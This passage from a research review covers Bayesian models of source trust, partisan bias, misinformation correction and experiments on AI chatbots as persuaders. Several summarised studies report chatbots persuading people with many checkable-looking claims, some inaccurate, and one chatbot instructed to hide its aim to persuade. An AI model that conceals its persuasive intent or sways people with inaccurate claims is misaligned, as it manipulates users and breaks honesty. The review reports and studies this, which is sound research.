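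Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024) simulated networks of 30, 60 and 90 listeners. They counted a group as polarised if at least one member ended more than 99.9 per cent sure that a claim was true and at least one other was equally sure it was false. Judging sources by how well their claims fit the listener's existing beliefs produced polarisation, and so did communication between listeners. Together, the two could produce more polarisation than the sum of their separate effects, and this extra polarisation increased with the size of the network.

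The effect of network size is less certain than the other findings. A larger group has more chances to include two people at opposite extremes, so some of the increase could come from the definition alone. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow reject this explanation because isolated listeners with fixed trust showed no such increase. But those listeners received only about five reports each on average. They would have needed about eleven more reports on one side than on the other to become 99.9 per cent sure, so hardly any of them could have counted as extreme in a group of any size.

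### Is partisan distrust rational?

*Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources* (Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang, 2024) cites a 2020 Pew Research Center survey in which 75 per cent of conservative Republicans trusted news from Fox News and 77 per cent of liberal Democrats distrusted it. The paper's simulations show that a gap like this could arise among people who care only about the truth. The rival explanation is motivated reasoning, in which people trust a source more when it tells them what they want to believe.

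Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that the two most common experimental designs often cannot separate these explanations. In one, researchers give every participant the same description of a study's methods but vary whether its conclusion suits the participant's party. A participant who rates the methods worse when the conclusion is unwelcome may be defending her party, or she may find the conclusion improbable, which under Bayes' rule is a reason to doubt the study. In the earlier worked example, which involved no motivated reasoning, a listener's trust in a source rose from 0.60 to 0.68 after a claim she thought likely and fell to 0.47 after one she thought unlikely.

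In the other design, researchers attribute the same information to a friendly or an unfriendly source. This changes what participants want to believe, but it also changes the evidence. A Democrat who has often found Republican politicians to be wrong has a reason to discount their endorsement, regardless of what she wants to be true.

Michael Thaler designed the experiment in *The Fake News Effect* to avoid the first problem. As described earlier, a truthful or a lying source told participants whether the answer lay above or below their own median guess, so neither message should have surprised them more than the other. Thaler's model adds a term for motive to Bayes' rule:

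log(posterior odds that the source is truthful) = log(prior odds) + log(likelihood ratio) + motive

The likelihood ratio here is 1, so its logarithm is zero. If people still trust welcome messages more than unwelcome ones, only the motive term can explain the difference.

The questions covered nine political topics, such as the American murder rate at the end of Barack Obama's presidency, and participants could earn a bonus for accurate answers. The 897 who preferred one party thought that messages favouring their own side were 9 percentage points more likely to come from the truthful source than messages favouring the other side. The gap appeared on eight of the nine topics and was wider among stronger partisans. Trust in messages on neutral topics fell between the two. A replication a year later gave similar results.

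On the political topics, participants also trusted false messages 6 points more than true ones. When a participant's guess was too high, the false message said the answer was even higher. Participants who had guessed too high out of wishful thinking would have welcomed that message.

These effects are moderate. Participants rated political messages as 57 per cent likely to be true on average, so a likelihood ratio of about 1.4 or 1.5 would produce a gap of 9 points.

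The best defence of the rational account is that participants' first guesses may not have matched what they believed on reflection. Suppose a participant's guess was slightly off, and on reflection she thought there was a 54.5 per cent chance that the answer lay on her party's side of it. Under Bayes' rule, she would then give a welcome message a 54.5 per cent chance of being true and an unwelcome one 45.5 per cent, which accounts for the whole gap. Thaler acknowledges that guesses biased in this direction could produce his results. He finds that people spent about 15 seconds on each message, whether welcome or unwelcome, which suggests that they did not think harder about the welcome ones. But second thoughts could have drawn them towards their party's answer in both cases.

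However, to explain the results, small errors of this kind would have to lean the same way on topic after topic, and more strongly among committed partisans. And if people drift towards their party's answer whenever they think again, that drift looks a lot like motivated reasoning. Thaler also argues that participants weren't just cheering for their side, because those who had the chance to guess again were more likely to follow a message that favoured their party. People who had already used their first guess to cheer would have had no reason to move further.

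*Bayesian or biased?* compared people's final political beliefs with those of an unbiased Bayesian. It found little evidence that analytic thinkers deviated more in their party's favour, and their beliefs were consistently closer to the Bayesian standard. This counts against some psychologists' suggestion that people who reason well are more biased than others because they use that skill to defend their party. But people at every skill level could still share a modest bias like the one Thaler measured.

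A cleaner test would change what people want to be true without changing what they know. Merola argues in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* that nobody has yet done this cleanly. Thaler randomised the messages but not the motives, since his participants were already Democrats or Republicans.

### How a small bias can become a large gap in trust

The two explanations may also work together. In the model of Gentzkow and colleagues, a reader never finds out the true answers, so she judges news sources by how often they agree with her own reasoning. Her reasoning is only weakly related to the truth and leans slightly towards her party, but she is sure that it is unbiased. Apart from this mistake, she follows Bayes' rule. When she knows how accurate her reasoning is, her trust in a source eventually settles at

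trust = source's accuracy + (reader's bias × source's bias) / accuracy of reader's reasoning

Accuracy here means correlation with the truth, and bias means correlation with a party's position. Suppose the reader's own reasoning has an accuracy of 0.2 and a bias of 0.1.

| Source | Accuracy | Bias | Trust of an unbiased reader | Trust of the slightly biased reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.6 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
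| Her own side | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| The other side | 0.3 | −0.7 | 0.30 | −0.05 |

She trusts her own side's outlet slightly more than a neutral one that is twice as accurate, and she does not trust the other side's outlet at all. This happens because she knows her own reasoning is poor. She expects it to have a correlation of only 0.2 with even a perfect source, so she treats a little extra agreement as a sign of much greater accuracy. The bias she shares with her side's outlet adds just 0.07 to the correlation, but she divides this by 0.2 and credits the outlet with an extra 0.35 in accuracy.

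A wide partisan gap in trust is therefore poor evidence of strong motivated reasoning. The initial bias could be as small as the one in Thaler's experiment, which Gentzkow and colleagues cite as evidence that people underestimate their own biases. The bias also need not come from a motive. In their example, someone finds it easier to think of the benefits of teachers' unions than of the costs because they went to good public schools.

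In this model, reading more varied news sometimes reduces polarisation, as people often suggest it will. It can also leave the disagreement unchanged or make it worse, because the reader judges every new source by the same biased reasoning. Clear feedback, like that in the first experiment on the alien planet, would give her a better basis for judging sources, but political news seldom provides it.

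## What happens when doubts about the source come after the message?

Readers often learn that a source was biased or incompetent only after they have read its message. A newspaper might quote a researcher who praises a drug, then report a week later that the manufacturer was paying him. Under Bayes' rule, a reader who knows about both the praise and the payment should end with the same belief whichever she learned about first.

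Suppose she gave the claim about the drug a prior probability of 0.30 and assigned the researcher's word a likelihood ratio of 4, which raised her belief to 0.63. If she then learns that he would have praised the drug whatever the evidence, the ratio is really 1 and her belief should return to 0.30. It shouldn't fall lower unless she takes his praise as a sign that the drug doesn't work. If the payments only make her less sure of him, some of the increase should remain. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, cutting her trust from 0.6 to 0.2 lowers the ratio to 1.5, which leaves her belief at 0.39.

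To correct for doubts that arise after the message, a person has to remember how much the source's word raised her belief. Someone who remembers only that a drug probably works doesn't know how much to lower that belief. Experiments that introduce doubts late therefore partly test what people remember.

### Discrediting the source

Ecker, Prike and colleagues (2024), in *Don't believe them! Reducing misinformation influence through source discreditation*, gave 292 Americans five invented news articles. Each article had five versions, and each participant read one article in each version. In one article, a health researcher said that Cendexyl, a blood pressure drug, also relieved the symptoms of menopause. One version left this claim unchallenged, and another omitted it. In the other three, a gynaecologist then said that the claim was entirely false, that the researcher had not disclosed funding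 from the drug's manufacturer, or both.

After a one-minute word puzzle, participants answered questions whose answers depended on the claim, such as whether health insurance should cover Cendexyl for menopause. Higher scores (out of 10) mean they relied more on the false claim.

| Version of the article | Reliance on the claim | Share of the claim's effect removed |
|---|---|---|
| No false claim | 4.11 | – |
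| Claim unchallenged | 6.87 | 0% |
| Source discredited | 5.17 | 62% |
| Claim corrected | 4.62 | 82% |
| Both | 4.17 | 98% |

Correcting the claim worked better than discrediting the researcher. This makes sense because a gynaecologist's denial is evidence against the claim, while a conflict of interest only weakens the evidence for it. Readers weren't necessarily wrong to keep giving the claim some weight after the attack on the researcher, since a paid researcher can still be right more often than chance. However, every challenge also included an instruction to disregard the original information, even when it attacked only the source, so some of the 62 per cent may be due to that instruction.

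In the second experiment, with 564 Americans, the false claim came either from a person or from an invented outlet such as *Frontier Magazine*. The article then accused the source of a conflict of interest or of a history of false and misleading claims. Participants also rated the source's credibility and how much they would believe new claims from it. Scores are out of 10, with the person's first and the outlet's second.

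| Version of the article | Reliance on the claim | Credibility of the source | Belief in new claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| No false claim | 3.90 / 4.28 | – | – |
| Claim unchallenged | 6.63 / 6.71 | 6.56 / 6.48 | 5.86 / 5.89 |
| Conflict of interest | 5.09 / 5.18 | 4.26 / 4.64 | 4.60 / 4.70 |
| History of false claims | 4.71 / 5.30 | 3.59 / 4.48 | 4.10 / 4.63 |

The attacks removed between 56 and 70 per cent of the claim's effect. A history of false claims did slightly more damage to a person than to an outlet, perhaps because readers expect any outlet that publishes a lot quickly to get some things wrong. Credibility ratings fell to around 4, so participants had not concluded that the source was worthless, which helps explain why they still relied on the claim to some extent.

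The attacks also lowered belief in claims the source had not yet made, such as one about a different drug for a different condition. So participants had changed their view of the source as well as of the original claim.

Other studies give less consistent results. Ecker and colleagues describe an experiment by Barnes and colleagues (2018) in which accusing a scientist of a conflict of interest or of fabricating data reduced belief as much as disputing the scientist's claims did. Calling the scientist sloppy had no effect. In a study by Wood and colleagues, discrediting opponents of vaccination did not reduce false beliefs about vaccines. People may already have firm opinions about such opponents, whereas nobody had any loyalty to *Frontier Magazine*.

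### Why corrected claims keep some of their influence

When people keep relying on information after it has been corrected, psychologists call this the continued influence effect. *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* describes a well-known version of the task, in which Johnson and Seifert (1994) had people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report implied that somebody had stored flammable materials carelessly, and a later one corrected it. In experiments of this kind, people keep using the corrected information to explain the event, even when they remember the correction.

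One main explanation is that people remember both the claim and the correction, but the claim comes to mind more easily. The other is that people build a picture of what happened, called a situation model, and are reluctant to remove a cause if that leaves the event unexplained. *Exploring factors that mitigate the continued influence of misinformation* (Kan, Pizzonia and colleagues, 2021) reports three studies in which corrections consistently worked better when they supplied another explanation for the event. This supports the second view, but Bayes' rule predicts it too. Learning that faulty wiring caused a fire is a stronger reason to stop blaming the paint than learning only that nobody has proof about the paint.

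The corrector's credibility also matters. Guillory and Geraci (2013) found that corrections from credible sources reduced continued influence more. Later work, including experiments by Ecker and Antonio (2021), suggested that this depended more on trustworthiness than on expertise. Trustworthiness matters because a company's chief engineer may know exactly what happened and still deny it. But a Bayesian reader should also discount an honest person who doesn't know the facts. Expertise may have had less effect because participants assumed that anybody quoted in a news report knew the facts.

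A corrector's reliability doesn't always matter. In *Vaccination against misinformation*, Buczel, Szyszka and colleagues (2022) found that it made a difference only to participants they had prepared in advance to resist misinformation.

### When continued influence is reasonable

Researchers have usually treated continued influence as a bias. In *The rational continued influence of misinformation*, Connor Desai, Pilditch and Madsen (2020) argue that this view overlooks how reliable each source seems and that the correction comes second. Suppose a claim with a prior of 0.30 comes from a source with a likelihood ratio of 4. If an equally reliable and independent source denies it, belief returns to 0.30. If the denial is only half as strong, belief should be 0.46. In *Relative source credibility affects the continued influence effect*, Hey, Schaper and Bayen (2025) likewise call continued influence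 rational when the corrector is less credible than the original source.

The order matters because the second source usually knows what the first one said. A company accused of dumping waste will probably deny it whether or not it is guilty. If it would deny the accusation 90 per cent of the time when innocent and 60 per cent when guilty, the denial divides the odds of guilt by only 1.5. A reader who put the probability of guilt at 0.63 should then lower it to 0.53, still well above where she began.

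Madsen, Connor Desai and Pilditch (2019), in *Source reliability and the continued influence effect of misinformation*, tested this argument with 101 people and four news stories. Participants estimated how reliable the sources were and how likely the sources were to make mistakes. The researchers put the average estimates into a Bayesian model, which implied that belief should stay above its starting point after the correction, but participants' belief fell below it. Participants also lost trust in sources who contradicted themselves or each other, as the model predicted.

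The experiment is therefore poor evidence that people's continued reliance is rational. Its other measure, a set of comprehension questions, doesn't help much, because in one passage the paper describes the answers as showing continued influence, and in another as showing none. The general argument is still sound. People who believe a corrected claim more than those who never saw it aren't necessarily making an error. To show that they are, an experiment has to show that they had good reason to trust the correction fully.

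### Learning about the source before or after the message

*The continued influence effect and situation models* (Hey, Schaper and Bayen, 2026) reports an experiment that compared early and late information about sources, with 435 young adults in Britain. Participants read about a waterworks that stopped taking water from a river because of dead fish. One man said a pharmaceutical company had dumped chemicals in the river, and another later said there was no evidence against the company. Each man was either a journalist who had reported something accurately in the past or a blogger who had spread something misleading.

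Half the participants learned this just before reading each man's statement. The other half learned it only after reading the statement and answering nine questions about what they thought was going on. Everyone then spent 45 minutes on arithmetic, reasoning tests and *The Great Gatsby* before rating several claims, including one that the company should take responsibility.

When participants knew about the sources beforehand, a credible accuser raised agreement with the accusation by about 0.7 standard deviations, and a credible corrector lowered it by about 0.6. When they learned about the sources afterwards, the differences were 0.1 or less and could be due to chance, although the margins of error don't rule out an effect of about a third of a standard deviation.

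Participants who hadn't yet learned the accuser's identity believed him about as much as those who knew he was a reputable journalist. This fits the suggestion that the students in Nadarevic and colleagues' experiments assumed unlabelled statements came from somebody well informed. If people give unknown sources the benefit of the doubt, late information about a source has to change their belief more when the source is bad than when it is good.

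Hey and colleagues conclude that credibility affects how people build their picture of an event, and that people don't rebuild that picture later. But the participants may have forgotten which man was the blogger. Although they rated the journalist as more credible at the end, they had the descriptions in front of them again, so this didn't test their memory.

The results also seem to conflict with those of Ecker and colleagues, who reduced reliance on a claim by discrediting its source afterward. Their participants read articles that gave a reason to doubt the source immediately after the claim, then answered the questions within minutes. In the waterworks experiment, participants had already written down their interpretation, nobody suggested that they reconsider it, and the final test came much later. Any of these differences could explain the discrepancy.

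### Forgetting the source

During the Second World War, Hovland and his colleagues found that an army propaganda film had changed soldiers' opinions more after nine weeks than after five days. They called this a sleeper effect. They first suggested that people forget an untrustworthy source sooner than its message. But in the Yale experiment with Oppenheimer and *Pravda*, students could still name the distrusted sources at a later test. Hovland and Weiss therefore proposed that the source and the message become separated in memory. A student might remember both *Pravda* and the argument about submarines without connecting them.

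Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, pooled 72 data sets on how attitudes changed between a test just after the message and another an average of about two and a half weeks after the message. Positive figures mean that attitudes moved towards the message's position.

| What people received | Change over time (d) |
|---|---|
| Message with a reason to trust it | −0.21 |
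| Message alone | −0.11 |
| Message with a reason to doubt it | +0.08 |
| No message | +0.08 |

People who had a reason to doubt the message shifted their views slightly towards it, but no more than people who had never seen it. The difference in influence between trusted and distrusted sources shrinks over time mainly because messages from trusted sources become less persuasive.

The gain was larger, about 0.25, when the reason for doubt came after the message and people had been able and motivated to think about the arguments. There was no gain when the doubt came first. People who already distrust a source may pay little attention to its arguments or read them critically, so the arguments are less likely to persuade them later.

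Even this gain is better established for disclaimers, which tell people that a message is false, than for distrusted sources. The gain was 0.22 for disclaimers and only 0.02 for distrusted sources. When people learned about the distrusted source after the message, it was 0.09, with a margin of error that included zero. Old warnings that a distrusted source will gradually win people over therefore have rather weak support.

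People who had just read a message from a distrusted source agreed with it more than people who had read nothing (d = 0.19). This needn't be irrational, because the messages usually contained several arguments that readers could judge for themselves. Discrediting the author should remove only the part of a reader's belief that depended on the author's word.

Some direct evidence suggests that forgetting matters. Across 11 data sets, the sleeper effect was larger where fewer people remembered the reason for doubt. But in ten of the sets fewer than one person in ten remembered it, and in the other about a third did, so the pattern may depend heavily on a single study.

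Nadarevic and colleagues describe an experiment by Law in which participants read short marketing claims from either a trustworthy source, such as a consumer report, or an untrustworthy one, such as a television commercial. Fifteen minutes later, the participants judged the same claims, mixed with new ones, without seeing any sources. They rated claims from trustworthy sources as truer only when they remembered the source. When they had forgotten it, they rated even claims from untrustworthy sources as truer than new ones, presumably because of the repetition effect.

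A person who reads a false advertisement and forgets where she saw it may therefore be worse off than if she had never read it, even though she distrusted it at the time. But Law's participants weren't randomly assigned to remember or forget. They may have remembered the sources of claims they thought about more carefully, and that extra thought could also have affected their ratings.

### Timing and the three accounts

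The sources in the waterworks experiment denied the claim as well as asserting it, which provides much of what was missing from the experiments with the nurse and the drug addict. A journalist increased belief in the company's guilt when he accused it and reduced that belief when he cleared it. This favours the evidence account over the prior account, at least when people know the source in advance.

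A lower threshold for saying "true" probably doesn't explain the result either. Participants rated statements about the company 45 minutes later, and those statements didn't come from either man, so participants had nobody to defer to. The journalist must have changed what participants thought had happened at the river.

But the evidence account doesn't explain why the same information had no clear effect when it came late. People may weigh a message only as they read it and then remember mainly their conclusion. They may also use the source to interpret ambiguous details, as they did in Chaiken and Maheswaran's experiment, and they can't do that once they have finished reading. The prior account doesn't explain why late information ever has an effect. If a source worked only by setting expectations before the message, readers would not have relied less on the claim about Cendexyl when they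 later learned who had paid the researcher.

Reminding people of the source before a later test can help show whether they had forgotten what they knew about it or just weren't using it. Kelman and Hovland tried this in 1953. Kumkale and Albarracín calculated that agreement with a distrusted speaker fell by 0.21 standard deviations among people who got a reminder and rose by 0.11 among those who didn't. Chance could have produced the difference. If the difference is real, people can still use what they know about a source long after the message, provided something reminds them of it.

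## Does it matter whether people think the messenger is an AI?

An AI label might matter less in a conversation than on a headline. If a website names an AI system as the writer of a headline, the reader has little to judge except the claim and the label, so the source's word is almost the only evidence. In a ten-minute argument, the system can supply figures and examples that the person can weigh for herself, and the speaker's identity is only one piece of evidence among many.

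### Headlines with an AI label

*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. In the first, about 2,000 Americans saw 16 headlines, half true and half false, laid out like Facebook posts with no outlet named. Each headline came in two versions, the original and one that ChatGPT had written from the full article. Some participants saw an "AI-generated" label on ChatGPT's versions, some saw it on a mixture of both versions, and some saw no labels.

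The AI label lowered accuracy ratings of ChatGPT's headlines by 0.21 points on a six-point scale, less than the effect of about 0.3 points that a layperson's name had on a similar scale in Nadarevic and colleagues' experiments. Without labels, people rated ChatGPT's versions 0.23 points more accurate than the originals, so the label roughly cancelled that advantage. Headlines written by people were also rated less accurate when they were mistakenly given the AI label. A "False" label had about three times the effect of the AI label.

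The AI label reduced belief in true and false headlines by about the same amount. It therefore made people more sceptical but no better at telling true from false, much as a distrusted name would. As with other sources, this pattern alone doesn't show whether the label weakened the evidence, lowered the prior or raised the threshold for saying "true".

The second experiment varied the definition of "AI-generated." Some participants read that a journalist had written the article and AI had only improved the style, others that AI had written a first draft from a journalist's sources, and others that AI had chosen the topic and written everything. The label had no clear effect under the two definitions that involved a journalist. When participants were told that AI had done everything, the label lowered ratings by about as much as it did with no definition. Altay and Gilardi conclude that people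 who see an unexplained label assume AI did everything.

So the participants seem to have doubted headlines that no person had vouched for, rather than all machine-written text. In a study by Toff and Simon, which Altay and Gilardi describe, an AI label made readers trust full news articles less, but the effect was much smaller when they could see a list of the sources the AI had used. Both results fit the distinction between testimony and transmission, since people can trust an AI to relay a journalist's evidence while doubting its unsupported claims. But these experiments took place in 2023 and early 2024, and people have had much more experience with AI since.

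### Arguments with an AI label

A persuasive message gives readers more to judge. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some readers were told that an "expert AI model" had written it, some were told that a human policy expert had, and the rest were not told who wrote it.

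The messages raised support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. The AI and human labels had no significant effect on support, on ratings of the message's accuracy or on willingness to share it. Support rose by about one point less with the AI label than with the human one, with a margin of error from 2.9 points less to 0.8 points more. Compared with no label, the AI label changed support by 0.1 points, give or take 1.8.

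This conflicts less with the headline experiments than it appears to. Altay and Gilardi's label lowered a headline's rating by only about 2.7 per cent of the scale. Gallegos and colleagues could rule out a drop of that size in policy support when they compared the AI label with no label, but not when they compared it with the human label. They also described both the AI and the human as experts. Their experiment is good evidence that readers treat an expert AI and a human expert much alike, but it can't show how readers would treat an author they distrusted.

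In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) asked 955 people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, or some other belief that most experts reject, and then had GPT-4o argue against it for two rounds. Some participants thought they were talking to an AI and others to "an expert". Belief fell by about 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other beliefs. The description of the partner made no significant difference.

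A Bayes factor of about 518,000 to 1 favoured a model that left out both the partner's description and the partner's speaking style. That overstates the evidence about the description alone, because the losing model had six extra terms and a Bayes factor penalises unnecessary terms. The word "expert" also left doubt about whether the partner was human. In that group, 45 per cent of participants later wrote about their partner as a human, 21 per cent suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell.

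A more recent experiment had a different result. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) recruited 554 people in the United States and Britain with negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine. Most of them discussed a COVID-19 conspiracy theory they believed with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. One group knew that their partner was an AI. Another thought it was a journalist, a communication student or a trainee social worker, and the researchers added delays and spelling mistakes to make this believable. Belief fell by 7 points in the group that knew it was an AI and by about 13 in the group that thought it was human, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

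The gap may partly reflect who stayed in the sample. Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people from the human group who doubted that they were talking to a human, leaving about 180. If those 87 had changed their beliefs as much as the people who knew they were talking to an AI, the average fall in the full human group would have been about 11 points. If they had not changed their beliefs at all, it would have been about 9. The model also wrote in a blunt, informal style in both groups, which people might find odd in an AI.

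If the difference is real, the topic or the timing may explain it. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people are warier of AI when their own health is at stake, and that attitudes to chatbots may have worsened since the earlier study.

### Why conversations with AI persuade

Labels might have little effect because people are responding to what the AI says. In *Just the facts* (2025), Costello, Pennycook and Rand tested eight versions of the conspiracy conversation with 1,297 people, and belief still fell in most versions.

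In the largest study of the question, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue about 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. The models used eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to moral values. Telling them to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they were simply told to be persuasive. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Differences in the number of claims accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness across all the study's conditions.

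Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations, without telling people which they were talking to. In the first study, AI beat champion debaters by 4.6 points. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers held it to the length and speed of the debaters' messages, it made about 12, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The restriction didn't only reduce the number of claims, because short, slow messages also made the AI seem more human. But the AI's advantage almost disappeared in a statistical model that accounted for the number of claims.

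People hardly seem to have checked these claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Detail appears to persuade because it looks checkable, whether or not anybody checks it. In the 2025 experiments, asking models for facts and evidence made some of them less accurate. One version of GPT-4o got 62 per cent of its claims right under that instruction and 78 per cent under the others.

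### Warnings about bias and persuasive aims

Three research teams gave people a reason to suspect the chatbot's motives, which an AI label alone does not.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. One group saw no notice, and a second saw a prominent notice that the chatbot was an AI, roughly as the European Union's AI Act has required since August 2026. A third saw both the notice and the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for and an order to persuade people with facts while hiding that it was trying to persuade them.

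In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), ChatGPT argued with 2,144 Americans about an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some participants first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the opposing party. The strongest warning added a photograph of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with a leading politician from that party.

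In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book. For some of them, a chatbot promoted a randomly chosen fifth of the catalogue. One group knew in advance that the chatbot would promote certain books, and saw "Sponsored" next to those books.

| Experiment | What people learned | Persuasion without this information | Persuasion with it |
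|---|---|---|---|
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | The partner is an AI | 12.6 points out of 100 | 13.1 |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | It is an AI, and these are its instructions | 12.6 points out of 100 | 6.3 |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | It is biased against their party (strongest warning) | 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 | 0.86 |
| Salvi and colleagues | It promotes certain books, marked "Sponsored" | 61.2% chose a promoted book | 55.5% |

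The AI notice probably failed because it gave people no new information. In all three of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's groups, 98 or 99 per cent of people said afterwards that they had been talking to an AI.

Participants did learn something new from the instructions, and persuasion fell by half, as the evidence account would predict. A listener who knows that a chatbot has to argue for a policy has less reason to be impressed by its twenty arguments, because it could presumably have produced twenty against. The individual facts may still be true, so she should not ignore them entirely. But participants also learned that the chatbot had orders to conceal its aim, and this may have caused much of the drop. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested both disclosures together, so they can't separate their effects.

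DiGiuseppe and Robison's results suggest that warnings make people discount sound arguments too. Their chatbot defended what it identified as the consensus among economists and was instructed not to deceive or invent evidence, yet the strongest warning reduced its effect by 28 per cent (with a margin of error from 16 to 40). Participants also argued back more and wrote more. The experiment didn't include a chatbot arguing for a falsehood, so it doesn't show whether the warning would reduce the effect of false arguments any more than sound ones. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured support for policies, so their results don't show this either. But if listeners can't tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, it is hard to see how they could discount only the inaccurate ones.

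People may also have misapplied the warnings. Suppose a Republican who favours rent control believes that ChatGPT leans left. An argument against rent control from ChatGPT would then go against its supposed bias, so it should be more persuasive. But the warnings still reduced persuasion when DiGiuseppe and Robison took account of whether a mistaken belief matched the participant's party. People seem to have taken "biased" to mean "unreliable", although the study's sample may have been too small to detect moderate differences between participants whose mistaken beliefs matched their party and those whose beliefs didn't.

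The shopping experiment is the exception. Its fall of 5.7 points could be chance, although the reported standard errors also allow a fall of about 12. A "sponsored" label gives less reason for doubt than a list of secret instructions, because a publisher can pay to promote a good book. Participants were also choosing something to read, which depends more on taste than on truth. Many may have largely ignored the labels, since participants' average accuracy in identifying the promoted books was only 35 per cent.

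### Does detail make the source matter less?

Gallegos and colleagues think AI labels had little effect on their messages because logical, factual writing is credible whoever wrote it. They expect labels to hurt personal or emotional appeals more. On this view, the source matters less when a message is full of details that look checkable, which would explain why a label hurts a bare headline more than a reasoned argument.

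The formal models support this only if listeners can judge the details for themselves. But someone who hears 37 factual claims in 15 minutes can't judge most of them herself, so she has to trust the chatbot to relay the evidence correctly. According to the transmission formula, trust should then matter more when the evidence is strong.

The effect of the warnings is hard to reconcile with the idea that the source matters little when a message is detailed. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot used the same fact-heavy strategy in every group, yet telling people about its instructions still halved its effect. A simpler explanation for the weak effect of AI labels is that they barely changed anyone's trust. People either already knew they were talking to an AI or learned that an expert AI had replaced a human expert.

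Detailed arguments may reduce doubts about a speaker's expertise without reducing doubts about their trustworthiness. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) suggest that people may take the number of arguments as a sign of how strong a case is. People might equally take it as a sign of how much the speaker knows. A chatbot that gives one relevant figure after another soon seems well informed, whatever its listener assumed at the start. But a paid advocate can know as much as a neutral expert, so no quantity of facts shows that a speaker is honest. This distinction would explain why warnings about motive work when AI labels don't. It also fits Ballot and colleagues' finding that the human label's advantage was associated with a belief that the supposed human was more neutral.

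That explanation came after the results, and none of these experiments varied both the amount of detail and the reason for distrust. Building on Hackenburg and colleagues' restricted chatbot, researchers could warn some people about the motives of a chatbot that makes 12 claims and others about the motives of one that makes 37. If detail makes the source matter less, the warning should remove a smaller share of the 37-claim chatbot's effect.

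### Do people think AI is expert or impartial?

Labels could also have little average effect because people think well of AI in some respects and badly in others. If a reader dislikes machine-written text but believes that machines know more than people, these attitudes might cancel out. She would still be relying on the source as much as anyone to judge the message, but an experiment that compared only the averages would not detect it.

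Some evidence suggests that people treat AI as an expert. In *Understanding the Effects of AI-based Credibility Indicators*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) asked people whether health headlines were true. For most of the headlines, people working alone were right only 50 to 60 per cent of the time. Participants could see the judgments of earlier participants and of someone presented as an expert, and some also saw an AI's verdict. Incorrect AI verdicts misled participants, while accurate ones improved their judgments, especially when the AI disagreed with the expert. This held even when participants learned that the researchers had verified the expert's credentials.

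In exploratory analyses, the AI's verdict had more influence than the expert's. Part of that influence was indirect, because the AI had also swayed the earlier participants whose answers people could see. Even so, people gave a lot of weight to a bare verdict of "true" or "false". The same person might reasonably doubt a headline written by an AI but accept an AI's check of someone else's headline, because writing news requires knowing what happened, while checking a health claim mostly requires wide knowledge. The Colombian students who preferred to consult an AI on factual questions and a person on personal ones made a similar distinction.

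The evidence that people see AI as impartial is weaker. Ballot and colleagues cite earlier studies in which Republicans thought news and fact-checks were less biased when they came from an AI. But in their own experiment, people rated the partner labelled as an AI as less neutral than the supposed human (d = 0.52) and as a greater threat to their freedom to decide for themselves. Within the AI group, people who thought AI was better than humans at discussing their beliefs changed their minds more, but they gave that opinion after the conversation, so being persuaded may have improved their view of AI.

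Any reputation AI has for impartiality may also be easy to damage. Most of DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants who saw no warning had no strong opinion about ChatGPT's political bias, although Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think it was biased against them. A warning of a few sentences made members of both parties more likely to see it as biased against their side.

### Assistants that choose among sources

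An AI assistant that looks things up may have to choose between conflicting sources before its user sees any of them. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 language models pairs of conflicting facts about invented people, places and products. They attributed the facts to invented sources so that the models couldn't rely on what they had learned in training. The models generally favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. They also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. But repeating a less credible source's claim could reverse these preferences, much as familiarity outweighed the outlet in Nadarevic and colleagues' last experiment with students. Schuster and colleagues developed a training method that reduced this repetition bias by up to 79.2 per cent while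 keeping at least 72.5 per cent of the models' original preferences. They tested only models that anyone can download, and the assistants most people use may behave differently. A user who sees only the final answer can't tell whether the assistant chose a claim because of its source or because it was repeated.

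## Which defences based on trust protect people from false persuasion?

A health agency can try to protect people from a quack website by warning them not to trust it. How well the warning works depends on what it changes. Suppose the website makes one false claim and one true one, and a reader gives them prior probabilities of 0.30 and 0.70. Before the warning, she assigns a likelihood ratio of 4 to the website's claims. The table shows how strongly she should believe each claim after the website makes it.

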